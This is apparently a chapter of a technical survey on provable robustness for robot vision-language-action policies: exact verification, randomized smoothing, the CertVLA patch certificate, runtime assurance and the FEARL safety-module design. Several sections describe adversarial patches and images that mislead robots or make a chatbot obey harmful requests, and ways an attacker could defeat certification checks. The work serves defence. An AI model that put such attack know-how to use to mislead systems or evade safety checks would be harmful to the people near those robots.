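A safety filter can stop a misled robot from hitting a glass, but it doesn't stop a patch from misleading the robot. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this, but the evidence for it covers only the attacks that researchers have tried. New patches designed against the trained OpenVLA-OFT undid more than half of its gain on long tasks. Attackers have broken most defences that rested on experiments alone, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

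More testing can't prove that a bounded change will never alter the robot's action. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each one by a single brightness level, there are 3^150,528 possible images, a number with about 71,800 digits. Tests can try only a tiny fraction of these, and an attacker can search the rest for one that changes the action.

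A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers all of them at once. It states a threat model and some assumptions, and proves a limit on the model's output for every input that the threat model allows. (Certification, a regulator's approval of a whole machine, is a different thing.)

### Exact verification

Suppose a network f receives an image x, and an attacker may change each value in it by at most ε. The claim to prove is

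for every x′ with |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε at every position k, f(x′) stays in the permitted set

The permitted set of outputs is a single label for an image classifier, but for a robot it could be all gripper movements within a millimetre of the correct one. An exact verifier either proves that every allowed image produces a permitted output or finds a counterexample.

Many networks use a step called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the sign of every ReLU's input were known, the network would reduce to linear algebra and the claim would be easy to check. But a ReLU whose input could have either sign creates two cases, two such ReLUs create four, and 300 create 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

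There is probably no fast verification method that works for all networks. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method of finding one whenever one exists would also solve many other problems for which no fast general method is known.

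The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these expressions over all clauses, so that y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, a second output y₂ adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables, which is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is now the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

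NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Verifiers avoid most of the branching by calculating bounds. The simplest method passes a range of values through the network layer by layer, but it ignores how the values depend on each other. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds them to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The simple method treats the two intermediate results as unrelated and gives a range of −4 to 4.

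Better methods express each bound as a linear function of the original input, which preserves such dependencies. If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. Engineers call this branch and bound. A verifier that never splits is faster but may not reach an answer.

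### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by a proof or by a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, settled 3,108. These are some of the winner's results:

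| Network | Parameters | Permitted change | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One brightness level per value | 123 of 200 |

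VGG16 is large, but its older structure suits these methods. VLAs are built mainly from transformers. The attention step in a transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds much harder to calculate. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of normal images correctly. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest images, so the winner would do better on an ordinary sample.

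Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that its proofs are correct, because the benchmark's designers had also removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty proof would be hard to detect. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, is 24 times as large as VGG16 and more than 40,000 times as large as the transformers. The permitted changes are also tiny. In the object-recognition test, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The two-degree turn that made VIMA fail is 8,000 times as large.

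Training can make a network easier to verify, but it lowers the network's accuracy. In one set of image classifiers described by Ladner and colleagues, a network trained for changes of 2 brightness levels classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would be classified correctly under every such change. For changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

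*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Its end-to-end results are not strict proofs, because the method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation, and the researchers estimated the approximation error from samples and doubled it for safety. On a version with 355 million parameters, one input took about 45 minutes.

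Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the stored weights between two graphics processors and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but other data that the verifier keeps for each neuron then became the bottleneck. At present, exact verification is much better suited to a small separate module than to a whole VLA.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on large networks because it needs only their outputs. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and uses the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each answer appears.

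Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the probability of the top answer. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. In the worst case, the noisy copies that give another answer all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. The top answer's probability then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

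where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. This stays above one half, so that the top answer still wins, as long as r is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. At worst, an attack of length 0.3 lowers the top answer's share from 99% to 87%.

A radius of 0.58 is small for an image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each value to change by 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites attacks that change each value by at most 16 levels, about 40 times as much, and cut OpenVLA's success from 95% to under 5%.

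The noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels, which is far larger than the change it protects against. The network has to give the right answer on most of these noisy images, and VLAs are often bad at this, as Guo and colleagues found with π0. A developer would probably have to train the VLA on noise before smoothing it.

Nobody knows the exact probability of the top answer, so the software estimates it from a sample. Even if every noisy copy gives the same answer, a small sample supports only a modest lower bound. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, the best possible results are:

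| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

Reaching p = 0.99 requires at least 688 copies. π0 takes 73 milliseconds per copy, so it would need 50 seconds to process them one after another for a single action chunk.

### From labels to robot commands

Smoothing counts votes, so it needs a way to tell when two answers match, but two sentences from a language model may mean the same thing without sharing a word. Seferis and colleagues use a second model, called an oracle, to sort the outputs into classes. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", each command is a class and the oracle only has to correct typing errors. For free text, the oracle checks whether two answers mean the same thing, and if they do, the software adds their votes together.

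The oracle can make mistakes. If it assigns an answer to the wrong one of two classes with probability e, and the true share of the top class is p, the observed share is q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

For q = 0.95 and e = 0.02, the true share is 0.969. Mistakes push the observed share towards one half, so ignoring them gives a cautious estimate whenever e is below one half, even if its exact value is unknown.

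This holds only if the oracle errs equally often in both directions. Suppose it labels 20% of harmful answers harmless but never labels a harmless answer harmful. An even split between harmful and harmless answers would then look like 60% harmless, and the software would certify a radius when it should certify none.

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on image attacks that make a chatbot obey harmful requests, not on robots. They used the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, with the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. With 100 noisy copies, the average radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and half of its value with 10,000. These ratios are close to those implied by the table above. Using 80 to 100 copies instead of 1,000 reduced the share of requests certified at a given radius by about 10%.

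On four A100 graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Any number up to about 50 took close to 1.6 seconds, because the processors handled the copies in parallel. A robot that chooses between a few commands every few seconds could work at that speed, but an arm that needs a new movement several times a second could not.

The method also doesn't fit most VLAs, because their outputs are continuous. Two noisy images will rarely produce exactly the same seven numbers, so there is no majority to count. Smoothing also gives little protection against patches, which change a few pixels by a large amount. A patch of 38 by 38 pixels contains 4,332 values, and changing all of them from black to white moves the image a distance of 66, more than a hundred times the radius in the example.

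### CertVLA: covering a patch without finding it

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for continuous movements under patch attacks. The attacker may put anything into one region of each camera image that the defence protects, provided that the region fits inside a square P pixels wide. The patch may move between queries (requests to the VLA for a new action chunk).

The defence covers parts of the image with square masks. Let M be the width of a mask and s the spacing between neighbouring masks. Some mask is certain to cover the whole patch, wherever it is, if

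P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks 61 pixels wide, placed every 24 pixels, cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide needs eight positions in each direction, or 64 masks in total.

One of the 64 masked images is therefore free of the patch, but the software doesn't know which. CertVLA gets around this by masking twice. It applies a first mask i and computes the movement Aᵢ. Keeping mask i in place, it then adds each mask j in turn and computes the movements Aᵢⱼ. One of the second masks, j*, covers the patch. Since a mask overwrites everything beneath it,

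mask j* on mask i on the attacked image = mask j* on mask i on the clean image

The attacker can't influence the movement computed from this image. If Aᵢ agrees with all 64 double-masked movements, it must agree with this one, so the software doesn't need to identify it. The robot then carries out Aᵢ.

Masking-based defences for image classifiers already used this idea, but they could test for agreement by requiring identical labels. Two good robot movements usually differ slightly, so Lu and colleagues had to decide what counts as agreement between movements.

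### When two movements agree

For each number in the movement, CertVLA takes the difference between the single-masked and double-masked values and divides it by the largest difference possible from the single-masked value within the valid range. If the range is −1 to 1 and the value is 0.2 with one mask and 0.5 with two, the result is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The distance d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) is the average of these results over all the numbers in the part of the chunk that the robot will carry out.

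Some pairs of masks change the movement more than others even without an attack, for instance if the second mask hides the target. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on clean episodes and recorded the 95th percentile of the distance for each pair, Qᵢⱼ. The normalized disagreement score is

zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ

with a tiny constant added to Qᵢⱼ to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means that the movements differ by as much as this pair's 95th percentile on clean images.

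The software accepts a first mask i if zᵢⱼ ≤ τ for every second mask j. To set the threshold τ, Lu and colleagues use a separate group of clean episodes and calculate one score for each:

S = the maximum over queries of the minimum over i of the maximum over j of zᵢⱼ

Read from the inside out, this expression takes the worst second mask for each first mask, then the best first mask for each query, then the worst query in the episode. S is the smallest threshold at which every query in the episode would pass. The researchers then choose the threshold τ by conformal calibration, as in KnowNo, so that a new clean episode of the same kind passes with probability at least 1 − α.

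The following example has only three masks, invented scores and τ = 1.5.

| First mask | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 | not run | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | Accepted |
| 3 | not run | not run | not run | Not needed |

The zeros appear because applying the same mask a second time changes nothing. The software drops mask 1 at the first score above 1.5. Mask 2 passes all three checks, so the robot carries out A₂.

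### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem covers a single query. If the patch fits inside the certified square and the software accepts mask i, then some second mask j* covers the patch and

d(A*ᵢⱼ*, Aᵢ) ≤ τ·Qᵢⱼ*

(ignoring the tiny constant), where A*ᵢⱼ* is the double-masked movement that the policy would have computed from the clean image. This holds for any patch design, even one made by an attacker who knows the whole defence. It also doesn't depend on chance, because calibration affects only how often the software accepts a movement and how much difference it tolerates.

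The second theorem extends this to a whole episode. If the software accepts a mask at every query, then every chunk the robot carries out agrees, within the tolerance, with a movement that the patch could not influence. Each comparison uses the scene the robot has actually reached, so the theorem does not show that the robot followed the path it would have taken without the patch. Small permitted differences can add up over many steps.

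### The number of model runs

CertVLA first runs the policy once on the unmasked image. With 64 masks, each first mask then takes one run of its own and up to 64 more for the second masks. If the first mask passes, the total is

1 + 1 + 64 = 66 runs

If only the last one passes, and every earlier one fails at its last check, the total is

1 + 64 × (1 + 64) = 4,161 runs

At π0's 73 milliseconds per chunk, that is between 4.8 seconds and just over five minutes if the runs are done one after another, though several processors could share the work. Many of the runs are also redundant if all masks paint the same colour, because applying mask 3 and then mask 7 gives the same image as applying them in the reverse order. Storing the results would then reduce the maximum to 2,081 runs for a policy that always gives the same output for the same image. Using fewer masks would also save time, but each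 would have to be larger and would hide more of the scene.

### Results under attack

Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs on LIBERO against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. The defended success rate counts every completed task, while the certified success rate counts only those in which the software accepted a mask at every query. The table gives averages over four sets of tasks, in percent.

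| Model | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained on masked images | 94.00 | 82.50 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00 | 94.00 | 78.00 | 76.75 |
| π0 | 83.50 | 61.75 | 84.00 | 62.50 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.50 | 94.50 | 88.50 |

Under patch attack, all of OpenVLA-OFT's successes were certified, but about a quarter of π0's were not. On tasks that vary object positions, π0 completed 82% of episodes, but only 36% of episodes were both completed and certified. π0 starts from random numbers when it generates each chunk of actions, which may add to the disagreement between the actions it predicts from different masked images.

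The physical test was much less convincing. When picking up and placing an object, π0.5 succeeded in nine of 10 trials without a patch and four of 10 with one. CertVLA raised the number of successes under attack to six, three of which were also certified. A gain of two successes in 10 trials could easily be chance.

### What a certified episode leaves open

The software issues certificates while the robot is running, and OpenVLA-OFT's certified success rate of 94% is based on how many it issued under the patches in the test. A different patch could not make the software certify a movement outside the tolerance, but it could make the masked movements disagree, so that the software certifies nothing. The rate therefore doesn't guarantee that OpenVLA-OFT will complete at least 94% of tasks under every patch.

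If no first mask passes, CertVLA marks the movement as uncertified but still carries out the single-masked movement with the lowest score found before the checks stopped. An attacker who can't fool the check can therefore try to make it fail instead. Stopping the robot would close this gap but leave many tasks unfinished, because half of the successful trials in the physical test included at least one uncertified movement.

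Calibration gives only a weak guarantee of how often the check will pass. Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes will be accepted. With many calibration episodes and few tied scores, the expected share is also about half, so the 94% for OpenVLA-OFT is surprisingly high. Either the calibration set was small or the test episodes were easier to certify than the calibration episodes. A developer could lower α to 0.1 to guarantee 90%, but this would raise τ and let movements differ more.

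The tolerance also applies to an average, which can hide an important difference. Suppose a chunk has eight steps of seven numbers each, and one of the seven controls the gripper. Opening the gripper fully instead of closing it for four steps, with everything else unchanged, gives a distance of 4/56, or about 0.07. If the tolerance for that pair of masks is 0.08, the software accepts a movement that drops the cup.

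Lu and colleagues prove that a certified robot completes its task, but only by also assuming that every episode whose movements agree with the clean double-masked ones ends in success. They call this assumption dual-mask rollout correctness. It already contains most of the conclusion, and testing can support it but not prove it.

Agreement also does not mean that a movement is harmless. A policy that made the same movement whatever it saw would pass every check. If the policy chooses a movement that would hit someone's hand, and chooses it for the masked images too, the software can certify that movement. A mask might even cover the hand.

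The limit on the patch's size is also hard to guarantee in practice. A sticker next to the target looks larger in the wrist camera as the gripper approaches, and once it outgrows the certified square, neither theorem applies. The theorems don't cover a moved camera or a change of light either, because these alter the whole image.

### Why wording is harder to bound

Image certificates rely on a simple measure of change, such as brightness levels or the width of a patch. Instructions have no such measure, because counting changed letters ignores meaning. The number of possible instructions is not a useful measure either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, most of which are nonsense.

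One way to measure a change to an instruction is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. A verifier can then allow every number to change slightly, just as it does with pixels. But only certain points in this space correspond to real tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the changes they certify, of 0.001 to 0.002 per number, are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No other instruction that someone could type lies that close to the original, so a certificate of this size covers no rewording.

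A second approach starts from real paraphrases. For the competition's safeNLP benchmark, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted each into a point described by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

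Some of those counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces, so they don't show that the network would make mistakes on real users' sentences. The proofs don't cover every new paraphrase, because one can fall outside the box. They also cover only the final network, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that turns the sentence into numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tried a tighter shape than a box, built from five paraphrases of a sentence, on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They tried to certify which word a given part of the network attends to most, and succeeded in 43% to 57% of cases for one part and 0% to 57% for another. These results concern the network's inner workings and do not certify its answer.

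Lists of permitted substitutions give the clearest guarantee. If five words in an instruction each have three acceptable versions, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sentences, and a developer can run the policy on all of them. With the same starting noise each time, π0 would take about 18 seconds, and the result would be a complete proof for that list and that camera image. With 15 replaceable words, there are 14 million sentences, and the check would take 12 days. Since 2019, researchers have used bounds to cover long lists of word substitutions without trying every sentence, though in networks far smaller than a VLA.

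Smoothing would scale better, but it needs a random distribution of inputs around the original. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to the embeddings. They describe choosing a distribution of noisy prompts as an open problem, because text has no equivalent of Gaussian noise.

Even with a perfect verifier, someone would have to decide which sentences belong on the list. This is difficult, and some of Wu and colleagues' rewordings for VIMA may have changed the instruction's meaning. If the list includes a sentence that requires a different action, the certificate proves that the robot will act wrongly when given that sentence.

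## Building the robot so that only a small part needs proof

Exact verifiers can handle small networks but not a whole VLA. Some researchers conclude that nobody will soon verify a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data, such as an LLM or a VLA). They would leave the large model unverified and pass every safety-critical choice through a component small enough to verify. Aircraft engineers have long used a similar approach, called runtime assurance.

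### A capable controller with a simple fallback

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program under a timer and then checks that its output is in order, which takes one pass through the list. Another verified component prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or altering items. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

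A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, so the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. It has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one can stabilise it.

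The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor predicted a crash, and the fallback rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need a theory of how pilots make decisions, which is why the same pattern appeals to people who work with VLAs.

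The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, but acting too early can mean intervening unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by an aircraft collision-avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off. The system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the pattern to a drone and added a rule for returning control. At regular intervals, a decision module checks whether the drone could leave the safe region before the module can intervene. If so, a certified controller takes over and steers the drone into a smaller, safer region, where the faster controller can resume. The proof assumes accurate position estimates, and the case study had no wind and only fixed obstacles at known positions.

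Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the fallback needs no advance proof if software checks its plans as the machine runs. Hafez and colleagues used a similar idea when they let a robot run by GPT-4o continue with its last approved plan.

Systems built on foundation models usually have neither a certified operating region nor a verified fallback, according to Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these methods to language-model agents an open question, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols instead of broken hardware. This is a serious problem when the harm depends on what the agent meant to do,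 but matters less for collisions.

### How FEARL divides the policy

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, put the small component inside the policy, where it chooses every action. They call the design FEARL, short for Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning. Each decision has four steps:

1. A large controller, which can be a VLA, processes the camera image and the instruction. It outputs a context vector z, a list of 12 to 128 numbers that carries information about the task.
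2. A function called tanh squeezes each of these numbers into the range from −1 to 1.
3. Separate safety sensors supply another short list, s, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner.
4. A small network, the safety module, combines s and z and picks an action, for example forward, turn left or turn right.

The safety module has two layers of 32 units. With 11 distances, 16 context numbers and three actions, it contains about 2,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 256 million in the VLA backbone that supplies the context.

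Engineers state each safety rule in terms of the sensor readings. For a set R of readings, the verifier has to establish that

for every s in R and every z in [−1, 1]^d, the chosen action is not a forbidden one

where d is the length of the context vector. One indoor rule forbids moving forward when the distances straight ahead are 0.2 m or less. A forward step covers about 6 cm, so a robot that obeys the rule stops about 14 cm or more from a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards it covers about 35 cm in the same quarter of a second, so the rule alone can't prevent that collision.

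### Why the size of the change does not matter

If an attacker replaces the camera image with noise and the instruction with an order to ram the wall, the controller outputs a different context vector. Tanh still keeps every number in that vector between −1 and 1, so the proof already covers it. The laser scanner uses neither the image nor the instruction, so s stays the same. The safety module therefore still can't choose the forbidden action.

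This argument doesn't require limiting how many pixels change or defining an acceptable paraphrase, which are the main obstacles to certifying a VLA directly. It would hold even if someone replaced the controller's weights. But it covers only the stated rule, and a misled robot can still drive to the wrong place without breaking that rule.

A miniature example shows what the verifier has to check. Let s be the distance ahead in metres and z a single context number. The robot moves forward if

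10s − 3 + 2z > 0

and turns otherwise. The rule forbids moving forward when s ≤ 0.2. The most dangerous context is z = 1, which reduces the condition to s > 0.1. Up to 0.1 m, the robot turns whatever the context is, so the verifier can certify that range. Between 0.1 and 0.2 m, some contexts make the robot move forward, so it needs another safeguard there. If z had no limit, the verifier could not certify any distance covered by the rule. If training reduced the weight on z from 2 to 1, the verifier could certify the whole range, because the context could no longer outweigh a short distance.

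### Certifying most inputs and shielding the rest

A trained safety module usually breaks its rules somewhere, even if tests don't reveal it. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 small policies to move around a simple two-dimensional world. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them hit a wall.

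To solve this, they found the safe regions before deployment and used a shield, a kind of safety filter, only outside them. They found these regions with ε-ProVe, a method from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues' *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). ε-ProVe runs the network on n random inputs from a region and labels the region safe if every output is safe. If the outputs are mixed, it can split the region and test the parts.

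This sampling can miss a small unsafe area. If a share R of the region is safe, n random inputs will all be safe with probability Rⁿ. A clean sample therefore gives confidence

1 − Rⁿ

that at least a share R of the region is safe. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, the chance of missing an unsafe share of 0.5% is about 2 in 100 million. That is the chance for one region, and the search may label thousands. In its simulations, FEARL aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe.

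In the 2024 experiments on the two-dimensional world, Corsi and colleagues also ran an exact verifier on every region that ε-ProVe had labelled safe, because sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. This took about two hours per policy on a computer cluster. FEARL relies on ε-ProVe alone, which weakens the argument about arbitrary images and words. An attacker who controls the image also influences z, and could search for any unsafe inputs that the samples missed. Exact verifiers already handle networks larger than the safety module, so a developer could probably close this gap by using one.

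Using the shield selectively saves time when each check is slow. In the two-dimensional world, a shield that checked every step made the policy 31 to 40 times slower. Using it only in uncertified regions reduced this to 13 to 22 times. But that shield had 1,000 logical formulas to check, while FEARL's indoor rules only compare 11 distances with 0.2 m. For rules this simple, a shield could check every step with almost no delay, which would remove the uncertainty from sampling. Checking every step would not disturb the robot more than selective checking, since a shield leaves safe actions unchanged.

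The stronger reason to verify the policy is that the developer learns before deployment where it is safe by itself and where it depends on the shield. For an arm with continuous movements and many constraints, finding a safe replacement action could also be too slow to do at every step.

### How the violation bound weakens

Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

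violation rate ≤ ρ × D × V

Here ρ is the false-positive rate, the share of the certified volume that is unsafe. V is the certified volume as a share of all possible inputs. D is the peak occupancy density, which measures how concentrated the robot's time is. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, D would be 1. The bound holds with the verifier's stated confidence, as long as the shield stops every unsafe action outside the certified regions.

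Take ρ = 0.001 and V = 0.9. With D = 1, the robot breaks a rule in at most 0.09% of steps. A real robot spends most of its time in a few kinds of situation. If it divides its time evenly over just 2% of the input space, D is 50, and the bound becomes

0.001 × 50 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5% of steps

The missed unsafe inputs may all lie in the 2% that the robot uses, so the bound has to allow for that case.

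FEARL targets a ρ of 0.005, for which the same calculation gives 22.5%. The bound soon stops being useful as the number of sensors grows. Suppose each of the 11 laser distances stays within half of its possible range. The robot then uses at most 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, of the sensor space, so D is at least 2,048 and the bound is far above 100%. The bound therefore adds little to the evidence that FEARL is safe in practice, which has to come from the shield and test results.

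Two further bounds concern the shield's side effects. The share of steps spent in uncertified regions is at most D × (1 − V). The loss of task performance over T steps is at most

T × D × (1 − V) × the maximum return

where the return is the total reward in one episode. Corsi, Kim and Fox say that this explains why shielding costs little performance. But even in their easiest domain, with V = 0.994, T = 500 and the lowest possible D of 1, the bound allows a loss of three times the maximum return. That is too loose to explain anything.

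### Results in three simulated domains

In the first domain, Playground, a disc moves around a flat arena to a coloured target, and the rules stop it from approaching an edge that is already close. In the second, a simulated Stretch 2, a wheeled household robot, uses laser distance readings to cross a six-by-six-metre room. The researchers tested both a custom controller and SmolVLA in this domain. In the third, a four-legged Unitree GO2 walks around an outdoor area, with rules based on its position and heading. All figures are percentages except the verification time.

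| | Playground | Indoor, custom | Indoor, SmolVLA | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified volume | 99.4 | 78.9 | 91.2 | 82.7 |
| Success without shield | 100.0 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 89.6 |
| Success with shield | 100.0 | 71.3 | 68.2 | 87.2 |
| Violations without shield | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Violations with shield | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Steps overridden | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| Verification time | 23 seconds | 25 minutes | 45 minutes | 55 minutes |

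The robots learned their tasks even though a tiny network chose every action, and the shielded versions had no violations in 100 test episodes. This is encouraging, but violations were also uncommon without the shield.

The shield changed only about one in 90 of SmolVLA's actions, but success fell by 12 points. The violation rate without the shield was only 2.7%, so most of the lost successes were probably episodes that would have ended well. The shield may have blocked close passes that would not have led to contact, leaving the robot stuck. SmolVLA also had a larger certified volume than the custom controller but nine times as many overrides, so certified volume is a poor guide to how often the shield will act.

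The certified volume can also make a policy look safer than it is, because it includes inputs to which no rule applies, where any action counts as safe. The outdoor rules cover exactly a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. If the 82.7% refers to the whole input space, as Corsi, Kim and Fox describe it, the uncertified 17.3% could lie entirely within that quarter. The certificate would then cover only about 31% of the situations in which a rule applies. In Playground, the same calculation gives at least 98%.

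### The physical Stretch robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox then moved a policy from simulation to a real Stretch 2 without further training. The robot drove around a 2.5 by 1.8 metre area using a written instruction, its position from a tracking system and its own laser scanner. It used no camera images, so the experiment did not test whether a real robot stays safe when its images change.

In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but 27.8% of episodes (5 of 18) ended in a collision. Chance would produce a gap this large in about one comparison out of 20. With so few episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%. The shield acted in 7.8% of steps, far more often than in simulation.

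One failure shows the benefit of separate safety sensors. The tracking system reported a wrong position, which misled the part of the policy that works out where to go. The robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, because the laser scanner was unaffected.

The certificate for this robot looks weaker than reported. The stated settings give the verifier 100 sample points, and the reported confidence is 97.6% that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, 100 safe samples from one region give only 39% confidence in that claim. At 97.6% confidence, the limit on the unsafe share rises to about 3.7%. Unless the verifier drew more samples than the settings indicate, the physical result depends mainly on the shield.

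### What this leaves out for a robot arm

All of these robots choose between three or four actions and only move from place to place, whereas an arm needs continuous movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox say their method also allows continuous actions, but they tested only discrete ones. Passing all the information an arm needs for a delicate task through 16 numbers and two small layers might reduce performance much more than it does in navigation.

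The rules also have to leave the robot something safe to do. When an obstacle is close on one side, the indoor rules forbid the robot from turning toward that side or moving forward. In a narrow gap, with obstacles close on both sides, the robot has no permitted action, because its list of actions doesn't include standing still. The rules lack what Hobbs and colleagues call viability, which means that a safe action will always be available later.

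Every guarantee in FEARL assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the rule can be stated in terms of those readings. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a rule against putting a glass near a table's edge. To follow it, the robot has to recognise the glass, and the laser distances don't contain enough information to do that.

Some limits for arms do fit this approach, such as a maximum speed or a boundary around the workspace. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate robot arms and laboratory instruments, gives each device a file that lists the safety limits its software will enforce. An engineer sets these limits, and they don't come with a proof about the agent's behaviour.

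Handing someone a knife is harder. A rule to keep 0.2 m from people would prevent the handover altogether. The robot needs rules such as these:

- point the handle towards the person and the blade away;
- don't push the knife towards the hand;
- don't let go until the person has a firm grip.

A force sensor in the wrist could supply a trusted number for the last rule by measuring any pull on the handle. A trusted number for the blade's direction is harder to get. If the robot always takes the knife from the same holder with the same grasp, it can calculate the direction from its joint angles. If it picks the knife up from a cluttered counter, it probably needs a neural network to estimate the direction from a camera image. It needs another estimate for the position of the person's hand. An attacker who changes the image can then change s as well as z, so a proof that covers every z no longer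 helps.

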